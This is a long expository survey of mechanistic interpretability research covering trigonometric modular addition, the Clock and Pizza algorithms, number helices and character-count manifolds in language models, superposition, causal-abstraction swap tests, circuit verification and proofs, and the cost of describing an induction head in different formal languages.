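$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_k \cos\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{p}$$

A cosine reaches 1 only when its angle is a whole number of turns, so the right answer gets the highest possible score.

Take $p = 5$, a single frequency $k = 1$, and the sum 3 + 4. Each step around the circle is 72°, so 3 is at 216° and 4 is at 288°. The angles add up to 504°, which is one full turn plus 144°, the angle of 2. The scores are:

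| $c$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 |

A single frequency works poorly when $p$ is large. With $p = 113$ and $k = 1$, the right answer would score 1 and its two neighbours 0.998, so a tiny error could change the result. The network used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five have equal weight, the right answer scores 5, its neighbours score about −2, and no wrong answer scores above 2.6. According to *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), a network's random starting weights determine which frequencies it adopts.

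Nanda and colleagues tested this account by deleting parts of the computation. Removing any of the five frequencies from the scores made the predictions clearly worse, whereas removing everything else reduced the network's loss, a measure of its error, by 70 percent. When they removed the ten directions in the neurons' activations that carry the sines and cosines, the network did worse than guessing. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same trigonometric identities in a network that generates images of the answers.

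### The same answers from a table

A table with 25 entries also gives 2 as the answer to 3 + 4 modulo 5. So does an automaton with states 0 to 4 that starts at 0 and moves forward by each number it reads, returning to 0 after 4. It goes from 0 to 3 and then to 2. Both give the same output as an accurate network on every input, but they contain no angles, so they don't predict the effect of deleting a frequency.

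They also don't cover internal states that no input produces. Suppose we replace the vector for 3 with one halfway along the arc between 3 and 4, at 252°. The table has no entry for 3.5, but in a network that followed the trigonometric method exactly, adding 4 would give 180°, and the answers 2 and 3 would tie at 0.81.

A table is a better description of the network early in training, because the network memorized the training pairs in the first 1,400 passes. Over the next 8,000 passes, its loss stayed flat on both training and unseen pairs, but deleting the five frequencies increasingly damaged its answers on the training pairs. The network was replacing memorized answers with trigonometry while giving the same outputs on those pairs. According to *From Approximation to Emergence*, the trigonometric solution represents the whole addition table with a few shared waves rather than an independent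 entry for each pair.

### The Clock and the Pizza

Two networks that both use circles can add in different ways. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on addition modulo 59. They call the method above the Clock, and they found another, the Pizza, in a network whose attention always weights both inputs equally. That network averages the two points on the circle and uses the direction of their midpoint, rather than multiplying sines and cosines.

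With $p = 5$, the midpoint of 3 and 4 lies in the direction 252°, and the midpoint of 1 and 1 lies in the opposite direction, 72°. Both midpoints are therefore on the same line through the centre, and both sums equal 2 modulo 5. Each answer has its own line, and the regions around these lines look like slices of pizza. The network can treat opposite ends of a line alike using only absolute values, which ReLU neurons compute easily. The quantity $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$, and doubling either 252° or 72° gives 144°, the angle of 2.

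For one frequency, the resulting score is

$$\left|\cos\frac{\pi k(a-b)}{p}\right| \cdot \cos\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{p}$$

The first factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. This is 0.81 for 3 and 4 but only 0.31 for 0 and 2, which lie nearly opposite each other. The right answer to 0 + 2 therefore has a much smaller lead over the other answers. The network compensates by using several circles with different frequencies. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in a Pizza network, its accuracy fell to 33 percent.

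Both methods reached perfect accuracy, so the team had to tell them apart in other ways. When they isolated each main circle of that network, the Pizza formula explained 99 percent of the variation in its scores, and the Clock formula explained about 75 percent. Networks with partly adjustable attention changed from one method to the other as attention became stronger, and some may have combined the two. Only about a third of the one-layer transformers the team trained had clearly circular representations.

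Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, deny that the Clock and the Pizza are different algorithms. They downloaded one of each kind from Zhong's team's published networks and looked at the inputs to the neurons after attention. For the group of neurons they examined in each network, two dimensions captured more than 99 percent of the variation, and the points formed the same disc of midpoints. Statistics from hundreds of newly trained networks were also nearly identical for the two designs. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise in practice.

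This is strong evidence that the two kinds of network begin in the same way, but weaker evidence that they use the same algorithm throughout, because the disc describes only the inputs to the neurons. Zhong's team had measured the final scores, which depended much more on the gap between $a$ and $b$ in the Pizza network than in the Clock network. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) makes the opposite point about language models, which can represent numbers in similar ways and still differ fundamentally in how they are organized to use them.

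### Helices in language models

Ordinary language models also represent numbers using circles. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B add numbers from 0 to 99. They approximated each number's vector with nine quantities: the number itself, and a cosine and a sine for each of the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. The number gives a line and the cosine and sine pairs give circles, which together form a helix.

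One circle can correct a small error on another. To add 27 and 35 on the circle with period 10, the network adds their angles, 252° and 180°. The total is 432°, which is 72° past a full turn, so the last digit is 2. On the circle with period 100, the angles are 97.2° and 126°, and their sum of 223.2° is the angle of 62. A small error in that sum could change the answer to 61 or 63, but neither ends in 2, so the first circle rules them out.

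To test the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran GPT-J on a prompt with the first number changed, then inserted the original number's vector or an approximation of it. The real vector raised the score of the original answer by 8.34, the helix by 7.21, an approximation from the nine directions along which the vectors vary most by 6.13, and a nine-term polynomial by 3.09. The helix is therefore a good description for addition, but for multiplying by 1.5 it did worse than the nine directions (5.16 against 6.65), so it leaves out something the model uses in other tasks.

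In GPT-J, attention heads carry the helices for $a$ and $b$ to the last position. Feed-forward layers 14 to 18 then build the helix for $a+b$, and later layers turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the Clock, but they couldn't isolate the step that produces the helix for $a+b$ from those for $a$ and $b$. The Clock and the Pizza differ at this step, so the evidence supports addition on circles but doesn't establish which method the model uses.

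A model with a circular representation also doesn't necessarily compute with it. Llama-3.1-8B arranges the months in a circle of twelve, but Feucht and colleagues found that it doesn't rotate around that circle to answer which month is six months after August. It adds 6 and 8 with the same circles as in ordinary arithmetic, then converts 14 to February. They copied part of the layer 18 activations from questions about months into addition prompts, and the model often answered with the sum but never with a month. When the model had answered the original question wrongly, such as one about twenty months after October, it still gave the correct sum in 63 percent of swaps.

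Newer models may rely less on such circles. In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) found 22 directions in Gemma4-12B-it that control its answers to sums. The 11 that most resembled sines and cosines accounted for only 23 percent of the effect, compared with 84 percent in Llama3.1-8B. Gemma's representation was still geometric. Rotating and rescaling directions learned from sums in text raised their effect on sums in images from 53 to 91 percent of the effect of directions learned from images.

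### A character count on a curve

Language models also keep counts that their input doesn't state. If a text has lines of at most 50 characters, a model that predicts the next token must work out when to start a new line. Suppose the current line has 42 characters and the next word is "aluminum", which needs ten with its space and full stop. Only eight are left, so the model should break the line. A one-line program describes this: break if the next word, with its space and punctuation, is longer than the width minus the count.

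In the Anthropic study *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku counts the characters in a line. They wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and averaged the model's activations for each count from 1 to 150. The 150 averages lie along a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95 percent of their variation. A curve can keep the counts apart without long vectors, whereas a straight line would need either very long vectors or very small gaps between neighbouring counts. The model can also rotate a curve.

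The model detects the end of a line by comparing two similar curves, one for the number of characters in the current line and one for the width of the previous lines. An attention head rotates the curves so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width, which makes the head attend strongly to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full. The rotation raises the cosine similarity of the best-matching vectors from about 0.25 to nearly 1. A single head can't distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, so the model combines several heads with different offsets. Later, it represents the remaining space and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular directions, where a flat boundary separates words that fit from words that don't.

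Gurnee and colleagues tested the curve by replacing the part of the activations in those six dimensions with the average for a different count. This changed whether the model predicted a line break. Deleting the six dimensions had a large effect only where the next token was a line break.

They also used their account to find inputs that cause the model to make mistakes. Some counting heads attend to the previous line break, but in listings of code changes they attend to the marker `@@` instead. Inserting `@@` into the sentence about aluminum, without changing the line's length, drew these heads' attention away from the line break and disrupted the prediction of a new one, which had a probability of 0.79 before the insertion. Most of the 180 other character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect, whereas under the one-line program no pair would have any effect.

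### Superposition

The same study also describes the count using ten features, each of which responds to a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65. Usually two are active at once. Ten features in about six dimensions can't all be perpendicular, so activating one partly activates others. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* reports similar hill-shaped responses in openly available models.

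Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions. The autoencoder that supplied the atoms for GPT-2 small's attention rules has 32 times as many features as the vectors have entries, so most of the features' directions must overlap with others.

True-or-false atoms can become wrong when two features are present at once. For example, suppose five features have directions 72° apart in a plane, and each feature's atom is true if the vector's component in that direction exceeds 0.5. If only the feature at 0° is present, with strength 1, the component is 1 in its own direction, 0.31 in the two neighbouring directions and −0.81 in the other two, so all five atoms are correct. If the feature at 144° is also present with strength 1, the components at 0° and 144° are each 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, while the component at 72°, where the feature is absent, is 0.31 + 0.31 = 0.62. The atoms for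 these three features are then wrong.

Superposition therefore works best when few features are active together. A rule built from such atoms can be accurate on most texts and fail on an unusual combination of features. Moving the threshold doesn't help in the example, because the absent feature has a higher reading than the two that are present. Later layers receive the graded values, including the overlap, rather than a list of true and false statements.

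Overlap also complicates interventions, since deleting a group of directions may damage unrelated features that share them. Gurnee and colleagues considered this less of a problem for the character count, which is active on most tokens, so other features have little opportunity to share its space.

### Richer operations or finer atoms

One reply to these cases is that they only rule out languages without real numbers. A program with real-valued operations, such as D-RASP, can state the trigonometric method briefly. Here `A[k]` and `B[k]` are the angles of the two inputs:

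```
for k in 14, 35, 41, 42, 52:
    x[k] = cos(A[k])*cos(B[k]) - sin(A[k])*sin(B[k])
    y[k] = sin(A[k])*cos(B[k]) + cos(A[k])*sin(B[k])
score(c) = sum over k of x[k]*cos(2*pi*k*c/113)
                       + y[k]*sin(2*pi*k*c/113)
answer   = the c with the highest score
```

These few lines replace roughly 227,000 weights, and anyone who knows trigonometry can read them, but they only approximate the network. A weighted sum of the five cosines explains 95 percent of the variation in the network's scores, and a single frequency fits 433 of its 512 neurons well. The program is short because cosine is a basic operation in the language. A formula in Łukasiewicz logic would have to approximate each cosine with straight pieces, and it would get longer as the required accuracy increased.

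The opposite reply is to keep true-or-false atoms and make them finer. This always works for describing outputs on a finite set of inputs, because a table is enough. To describe the steps as well, we could use atoms such as "$a$ is at position 17 on the circle for $k = 14$". Each circle has 113 positions, so adding two positions takes 12,769 rules per circle, or 63,845 for all five. That is five times the number of entries in the table of answers, and the rules still don't include the final scores.

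Some neurons are better described with coarser atoms. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) describes each neuron by the set of numbers that activate it. For addition modulo 66, the activation of a neuron with frequency 11 depends only on a number's remainder on division by 6, and is positive for the remainders 5, 0 and 1. This condition is exact and discrete, and the activation takes only a few values. For addition modulo 67, the numbers don't fall into such classes, and the activation fades gradually with distance around the circle. A true-or-false atom then records which numbers activate the neuron but not how strongly, and the network needs the strengths to choose between the remaining candidates.

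The character count has the same problem. Ten features that are either on or off switch at no more than 20 points, so they divide the 150 counts into at most 21 groups, averaging about seven characters each. That is too coarse to determine whether a ten-character word fits into eight characters. Graded activations can distinguish counts within a group, but probes of the model's count are typically off by about five characters, so separating every count would be more precise than the model itself.

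Gurnee and colleagues think the discrete features may give a true description, but they call the extra pieces a "complexity tax" that the curve reduces. But finding the curve takes a lot of a researcher's time and requires knowing which quantity to look for. Their early attempts without features went poorly, partly because they hadn't realized the model tracks line width separately from the current count. For the parts of the computation that concern meaning, such as choosing the word "aluminum", they had no curve and relied on the features alone.

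## Testing a description against the network

Researchers test a description of a network in three main ways. They can compare its outputs with the network's on sample inputs, change the network's internal values and check whether the description predicts the effect, or prove a claim for every input. Existing proofs mostly concern outputs, so they don't replace tests that change internal values as evidence about the network's steps.

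### Agreement on samples

If a description and a network agree on 300 random inputs, one can conclude with 95 percent confidence that they disagree on at most 1 percent of all inputs. In general, ruling out an error rate above $\varepsilon$ with confidence $1-\delta$ takes $m$ inputs without a disagreement, where

$$m \ge \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

If one input reveals a disagreement, reaching the same conclusion takes about 473 inputs in total. Lowering the bound on the error rate to one in a million takes about 3 million inputs without a disagreement. These numbers don't depend on the size of the network or the number of possible inputs.

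The calculation assumes that the researchers fixed the description before they drew the samples. If they try a million candidates and keep one that passes, it may be a bad one that passed by luck. To guard against this, they can add the logarithm of the number of candidates to the numerator, which raises the number of inputs required from 300 to about 1,700. Alternatively, they can test the winner on 300 fresh inputs. A learner that makes repeated equivalence queries by sampling has the same problem, since each query is another chance to stop too early.

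The guarantee also holds only for the distribution the samples were drawn from, which is why testing on random strings missed the recurrent networks' errors on deeply nested brackets.

Small changes to the tested inputs can also break the agreement. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) searched image classifiers for circuits, here meaning subsets of neurons or filters that give nearly the same output scores as the whole network when everything else is set to zero. They first accepted circuits that passed on sampled images. They then joined the network and the circuit into one larger network with a shared input and ran a verifier, a program that computes guaranteed bounds on a network's outputs. The verifier checked whether any small change to the pixels of those images could make the two sets of scores differ by more than a fixed tolerance.

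Only 9.5 to 46.5 percent of the sampled circuits passed, depending on the dataset. When the team used the verifier during the search, every circuit passed, but each search took between 3 and 50 minutes instead of less than a second. The circuits were also slightly larger, averaging 19.2 filters instead of 16.5 on a standard set of small photographs. The verifier looks for the worst possible change, so some of the failures may be very rare in practice.

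### Swapping internal values

Two algorithms can agree on every input and still differ in their steps. For example, two algorithms can compute "(a and b) or c", where a, b and c are each true or false. Algorithm 1 computes $v$ = "a and b", then outputs "$v$ or c". Algorithm 2 computes $u$ = "a or c" and $w$ = "b or c", then outputs "$u$ and $w$". Both give the right answer for all eight combinations of values.

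Suppose a network has two hidden neurons, $h_1 = \max(0, a+b-1)$ and $h_2 = c$, and outputs 1 if $h_1 + h_2$ is at least ½. To test Algorithm 1, we guess that $h_1$ stores $v$. We run both the algorithm and the network on a base input, replace $v$ and $h_1$ with their values on a source input, and compare their outputs.

| Swapped variable | Base (a, b, c) | Source (a, b, c) | Algorithm's output after the swap | Network's output after the swap |
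|---|---|---|---|---|
| $v$ in Algorithm 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $w$ in Algorithm 2 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 0 |

Algorithm 1 passes this test. Algorithm 2 fails wherever we look for $w$ in the hidden layer. Both hidden neurons are 0 on the base and source inputs, so no swap of their values between the two runs can change the network's output.

The theory behind this test is called causal abstraction. A description is a causal abstraction of a network if corresponding interventions on the two always have corresponding effects. Researchers usually report the percentage of base and source pairs on which the outputs match after a swap. This percentage can be misleading. The example has 64 pairs, but swapping $v$ should change the output in only 12 of them. A neuron with no effect on the output would therefore match Algorithm 1 on the other 52 pairs and score 81 percent.

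A larger network rarely stores a variable in a single neuron, so researchers use an invertible map $\phi$ to rewrite the hidden vector in new coordinates. They replace some coordinates of $\phi(h_{\text{base}})$ with the corresponding coordinates of $\phi(h_{\text{source}})$, then apply $\phi^{-1}$ to return to the network's own coordinates. In the standard method, distributed alignment search, $\phi$ is a rotation trained to make the network's output after a swap match the description's output after the corresponding swap.

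*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even if a description and a network agree under all corresponding interventions, this doesn't establish where the network represents each variable.

### Maps that can match any algorithm

The result of a swap test depends heavily on which maps $\phi$ the researchers allow. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* proves that if $\phi$ can be any invertible function, then every algorithm for a task matches every network that solves the task, under fairly weak assumptions. The main ones are that each layer preserves enough information to identify the input, that each layer can lead to any output, and that the network is large enough to fit the algorithm's steps.

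The proof works because a swap usually creates a combination of coordinates that no single input produces. The map can send that combination to any hidden vector, including one that makes the network give the algorithm's answer. The map can therefore do the computation that the network was supposed to do. The theorem doesn't apply to the small Boolean network above because its hidden layer doesn't distinguish the input 1, 0, 0 from 0, 1, 0.

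The team also found such maps in practice. They used sentences that introduce two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and end just before the name of the person who receives something from the other. The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver was the first or second person named. When the map was a neural network, the algorithm matched language models almost perfectly, even models with random weights, which can't do the task at all.

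One reply is to test the map on new examples. When the team trained the map on some names and tested it on others, the match was poor. A variable that the network uses for this task should work for any name, so this test can expose a map that has only memorized its training examples.

Another reply is to allow only linear maps. In these experiments, their scores rose roughly in line with the model's ability. In August 2025, *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* reported no known case of a pretrained language model representing a causal variable non-linearly, although researchers had found such representations in small recurrent networks. Linear maps can handle the circles and curves found in language models, because each lies in a flat subspace of a few dimensions that researchers can swap as a whole.

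Linear maps can still produce false variables, like the one that appeared to choose verbs by gender. A more plausible case comes from arithmetic. Sutter and colleagues looked in Llama3.1-8B for a variable that records whether adding the units digits of a sum produces a carry. Replacing the carry value in 27 + 64 with the one from 18 + 11 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations alone couldn't reliably produce this effect, but following the rotation with a linear map on just two coordinates could.

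The model apparently doesn't need this "carry" variable. Deleting the two dimensions reduced its accuracy on addition from 99.1 to 98.8 percent, while deleting two random dimensions left it at 99.1 percent. The map had combined two unrelated directions, one that separates sums with a carry from sums without one and one that changes the answer. The same method could also make the "carry" shift answers by amounts other than ten. The two kinds of direction were aligned for the grammatical number of a subject, a variable that the model is known to use.

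The deletion test isn't conclusive by itself, because language models can sometimes compensate for missing parts. Still, a variable that passes the swap test, works on new material and is needed for the task has much better support than one that only passes the swap test.

### Many explanations for one network

Even without suspicious maps, several explanations can pass the same test. Méloux and colleagues searched exhaustively through their tiny parity network and found 85 circuits that computed parity perfectly on their own. On average, each circuit had 536 consistent interpretations of its neurons as logic gates. When they started from algorithms instead, they tested only two and found 159 places where one or the other matched the network perfectly under swaps.

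When the team widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations grew from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity, but the effect levelled off after four gates. In a network trained to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

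These counts include explanations that differ only slightly, and the networks are far smaller than language models. But Méloux and colleagues found that sparsity, as a measure of simplicity, couldn't single out one explanation, and they question whether one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an entirely different explanation.

They also consider whether an explanation needs to be unique. An engineer who wants to predict or control a network may accept any explanation that makes this possible. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues made a similar argument in 2024, when critics said that swap tests could activate normally dormant pathways. However, someone who wants to know how the network computes parity still has thousands of incompatible answers.

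Sun and Toneva instead ask whether two networks share an interpretation, without specifying what it is. They define two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Their score uses variants of each network in which only components outside the circuit have changed. It is close to 1 if each network's internal representations resemble the other network's as much as they resemble those of its own variants.

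The test was calibrated on the 600 transformers built from six known programs. Transformers built from the same program scored high. The four sorting programs averaged 0.43 among themselves but only 0.01 against the two programs that look for duplicates, so the score also reflects broader similarities between methods.

This avoids choosing one description before comparing networks, but it doesn't determine which description is right. Making the variants also requires knowing which components lie outside the circuit. For GPT-2 and Pythia, Sun and Toneva used circuits that other researchers had identified. If a network has many valid circuits, the result could depend on which one is used.

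### Proofs about a trained network

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used descriptions of networks to prove guarantees about the networks' accuracy. They trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each transformer had one attention head and no feed-forward layer. There are only about 16.8 million possible inputs, so they could also run the networks on all of them, and the average accuracy was 99.92 percent.

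The head in these networks gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next lower number, so 40 gets about 3.4 times as much as 39. It then copies the numbers it attends to, and the largest usually dominates.

Each proof combines a general theorem with a computation on a particular network's weights. The theorem guarantees that, for any network of this design, the computation never returns more than the network's true accuracy. The proof's length is roughly the number of operations in the computation. The computation assumes that any part of the network the description leaves out behaves in the worst possible way.

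The first reduction in the number of cases to check comes from attention taking a weighted average. If the network is right on certain simpler inputs, each with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the original input. For 5, 9, 50, 20, these simpler inputs include 5, 5, 50, 20 and 9, 9, 50, 20. The number of cases therefore grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, however long the input is.

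Shorter proofs also use the fact that attention to a number depends almost entirely on that number's size. They group all numbers well below the maximum and check only the worst case.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | $2^{47}$ | 99.9% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Also group small numbers together | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
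| Group small numbers, with a cruder bound on sums | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% |

The second proof needs about four million times fewer operations than the first, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. The third needs another 16 times fewer operations, but its guarantee drops by a further 25 points. The networks are equally accurate in every row, so the guarantees are lower only because of what the proofs leave out.

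Small errors are the main obstacle to shorter proofs. The attention scores come from multiplying several matrices, and the product is very close to a simple pattern. Replacing each matrix with a simple approximation first introduces only small errors, but their worst possible combination is orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which makes the guarantee worthless. Gross and colleagues expect this problem in larger networks too, because there may be no short explanation of why random errors don't build up from layer to layer.

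These proofs show how often the network gives the right output. They don't directly prove that it follows the described steps, and the proof with the best guarantee uses no description. The evidence about the steps comes from comparing proofs of similar length, where networks whose attention scores fitted the simple pattern more closely had better guarantees.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents the approach as a way to grade any explanation of a network's mechanism, regardless of how researchers found it. A more accurate explanation should give a tighter bound, and a simpler one should give a shorter proof. The verifier that Hadad and colleagues used handled larger image networks than this method has so far, but it covered only inputs near the chosen images. The guarantees of Gross and colleagues cover the whole input space.

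### The cost of comparing two descriptions

Researchers may want to know whether two descriptions in the same language agree on every input, for example when they have extracted rules from a network before and after further training. How hard this is to check depends on the language.

| Language | Deciding whether two descriptions agree |
|---|---|
| Horn clauses | polynomial time |
| Deterministic finite automata | polynomial time |
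| Propositional formulas | coNP-complete |
| Linear temporal logic | PSPACE-complete |
| Datalog with recursion | undecidable |
| Programs in general | undecidable |

Two sets of Horn clauses agree if each implies every clause in the other. To check whether a set implies `a and b → c`, we assume a and b, chain forward, and see whether we derive c or a contradiction. To compare two automata, we run them side by side and look for a reachable pair of states where one accepts and the other rejects. If each has 50 states, there are at most 2,500 pairs to visit.

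A single input on which two propositional formulas differ proves that they are not equivalent. Proving equivalence is harder because there may be exponentially many possible inputs. The problem is coNP-complete, so a polynomial-time method would imply P = NP.

Checking whether two temporal formulas agree on every string is PSPACE-complete, which makes it one of the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. The formulas apply to strings of any length, and the shortest string on which they differ may be exponentially longer than the formulas. If the only temporal operator is P ("at some earlier position"), the problem is coNP-complete, because any two formulas that differ do so on some short string. The same check is EXPSPACE-complete, which is harder still, for the hard-attention transformers that have the same expressive power as full temporal logic.

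"Undecidable" means that no algorithm gives the right answer for every pair of programs. Comparing Datalog programs is difficult because their rules can take their own conclusions as input without limit. The programs equivalent to graph networks apply their rules only once, so the small graphs used to check a rule's soundness are also enough to compare these programs.

### The cost of finding a circuit

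Finding a circuit to test can also take a lot of computation. Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham studied the complexity of this search, and Sun and Toneva cite their result that finding a minimal circuit is intractable. Earlier, *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) studied how hard it is to explain individual predictions, including those of feed-forward networks.

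An example from Hadad and colleagues shows why removing components one at a time isn't enough. A network has two input bits, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and six components. It outputs 1 if an odd number of the components are 1.

| Component | Value |
|---|---|
| $v_1$ | $x_2$ |
| $v_2$ and $v_3$ | $x_1$ |
| $v_4$ and $v_5$ | 1 if $x_1$ and $x_2$ differ |
| $v_6$ | 0 |

The duplicates cancel, so the network outputs $x_2$. The circuit {$v_1$, $v_2$, $v_3$} gives the same output and stops working if we remove any one component. But if we remove $v_2$ and $v_3$ together, $v_1$ still works alone. The circuit {$v_2$, $v_4$} also computes $x_2$, by a different method, and we can't remove anything from it without breaking it. A search can therefore find a circuit from which no single component can be removed and still miss the smallest circuit.

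Adolfi and colleagues proposed a weaker goal, a "quasi-minimal" circuit, which must contain at least one component whose removal breaks it. To find one, we put the components in order and use binary search to look for a point where adding the next component turns a failing circuit into a working one. This takes about ten checks in a network of 1,000 components. The guarantee is weak, since {$v_1$, $v_2$, $v_3$, $v_4$, $v_5$} qualifies in the example even though a single component would be enough.

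### What changed in late 2026

Some estimates of these running times relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that solving 3-SAT, a problem about propositional formulas, takes exponential time. In October 2026, OpenAI released a refutation that its AI had found. Lance Fortnow recounts in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that it came with a machine-checked proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic published its own refutation the same month, in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. Results that assumed the hypothesis, such as the claim that comparing propositional formulas must take exponential time in the worst case, no longer have that support. The completeness results in the table still hold because they don't depend on the hypothesis. P versus NP remains open, so there is no known polynomial-time method for comparing arbitrary propositional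 formulas.

Proving facts about particular programs also now takes much less human effort. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that the AI model Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. Anthropic's announcement, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, notes that such work has historically taken experts years. Verifying the seL4 operating system kernel, for example, took 20 person-years. The general problem is still undecidable, but researchers who extract a program from a network usually need to check only that program.

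Such a proof doesn't cover the network itself, as was also the case with the program for binary addition extracted from a recurrent network. Covering the network requires a proof about its weights, as in the work of Gross and colleagues. AI could make the general theorems in such proofs easier to write, but the guarantees would remain loose wherever nobody can explain why the network's small errors don't accumulate.

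## One computation written in five languages

An induction head finds the earlier occurrence of the current token and outputs the token that followed it. Writing this computation in each of the five languages shows how much the descriptions differ in length. We start with strings in which the current token has occurred at most once before, and not in the position just before it. In `BDACBDCBDA`, for example, the current token is the final A. The only earlier A is at position 3, and C follows it, so the output is C.

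### With one earlier occurrence

A Horn clause for this case is `token 10 is A and token 3 is A and token 4 is C → output is C`. The earlier occurrence can be at any of positions 1 to 8, and four tokens form 16 ordered pairs, so strings of length 10 need 8 × 16 = 128 clauses. A quarter of these pair a token with itself and never apply under our assumption, so 96 would be enough. GPT-2 takes up to 1,024 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,257, so it would need 1,022 × 50,257², or about 2.6 trillion, clauses to cover the last position and about 1.3 quadrillion to cover every position.

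Intermediate atoms make the list much shorter. We can split the clause above into `token 10 is A and token 3 is A → match at 3` and `match at 3 and token 4 is C → output is C`. This takes 32 clauses of each kind, or 64 in total, while GPT-2 would need about 103 million. The new atoms are also a better guess at what the network does, since they play the role of attention scores. But the list still grows with the length of the text. Huang and colleagues make the same objection to circuits. A circuit for copying would connect the prediction to every earlier position, because the relevant pair could be anywhere.

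Full propositional logic saves little here. It can join all the cases for one output token with "or", but the four resulting DNF formulas still have 128 terms and 384 atoms in total. Nesting the "ands" and "ors" reduces the number of atoms to 272.

One first-order rule covers every length, position and vocabulary:

`token(x,t) and token(y,t) and y < x and next(y,z) and token(z,u) → output(x,u)`

The rule is this short because `t` and `u` range over tokens as well as `x`, `y` and `z` over positions. Logics for strings usually treat tokens as labels, and then we need 16 rules, one for each pair. Temporal logic can state each of these using only P ("at some earlier position"). For the pair A and C, the formula is

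$$A \wedge \mathsf{P}\,(C \wedge \mathsf{P}A \wedge \neg\mathsf{P}\mathsf{P}A)$$

The part in brackets picks out a C that has an A before it but no A two or more places before it, so the A must be directly before the C.

A finite automaton reads from left to right, and any token may come up again, so it has to store the last successor of every token. Each of the four tokens has five possibilities (four successors, or none yet), and the automaton also needs the current token in order to record what follows it. This gives at most 5⁴ × 4 = 2,500 states, however long the text is. Real strings can produce only 468 of them, partly because a token can't be a successor without having occurred. With ten tokens, over 10 billion states can occur. For GPT-2's vocabulary, the upper limit on the number of states has about 236,000 digits.

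A RASP program needs only two attention steps, the same two as in the copying program that Huang and colleagues extracted. The first stores each position's preceding token, and the second finds a stored token that equals the current one. The number of lines stays the same for any input length or vocabulary.

*One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) proves that a single attention layer of fixed size and precision is not enough for long strings. The proof uses strings of the form $e_1 f_1 e_2 f_2 \dots e_k f_k\,?$, where each $f_i$ is an arbitrary bit, one of the $e_i$ is a question mark and the others are 0. The right output is the bit after the earlier question mark. Suppose Alice knows all the bits and Bob knows only where that question mark is. An attention head takes a weighted average, so Alice can add up the contributions of her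 positions and send Bob one vector and one total weight per head, which is enough for him to calculate the output. Since Alice doesn't know which bit Bob needs, her message must contain at least $k$ bits. The number of heads times the vector size times the precision must therefore grow in proportion to the length of the string. With two layers, the number of heads and the vector size can stay fixed, and the precision needs to grow only with the logarithm of the length.

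The question mark occurs only once earlier in these strings, so the theorem applies even to the easy version of the job. But the theorem doesn't settle what a network can do at realistic lengths, because a string of 1,023 tokens contains only 511 bits, while the 12 heads in one layer of GPT-2 small output 768 numbers, or about 12,000 bits at 16-bit precision.

### With several earlier occurrences

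*The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), a collection of hand-built constructions, uses the string `ACABDACDCA`. The final A has three earlier occurrences, followed by C, B and C. One version of the task is to output the token that followed the most recent earlier occurrence, and another is to output the most frequent successor. Both give C here, but they can differ at position 9, where the current token is C. D followed the most recent earlier C, whereas A and D are tied for frequency.

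The earlier Horn clauses now derive both B and C for the final A, and adding clauses cannot remove B. To get only the most recent occurrence, each clause needs a condition that no later A intervenes, which requires negation. Horn clauses can imitate negation here because every position holds exactly one token, so "token 9 is not A" means that token 9 is B, C or D. Writing out every alternative turns the 96 useful clauses into 39,360. Helper atoms such as `token 9 is not A`, each derived by three short rules, reduce the total to 180.

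The other solution is to give the clauses an order of priority. If we list the clauses for position 8 first, then those for position 7 and so on, and stop at the first one that applies, the 96 clauses work unchanged. Prolog behaves this way. *Inductive logic programming at 30* (2020) notes that the order of clauses has a major influence on a Prolog program's results, while Datalog is purely declarative. But a description with priorities is no longer a plain set of Horn clauses, so the theorems about Horn clauses don't cover it.

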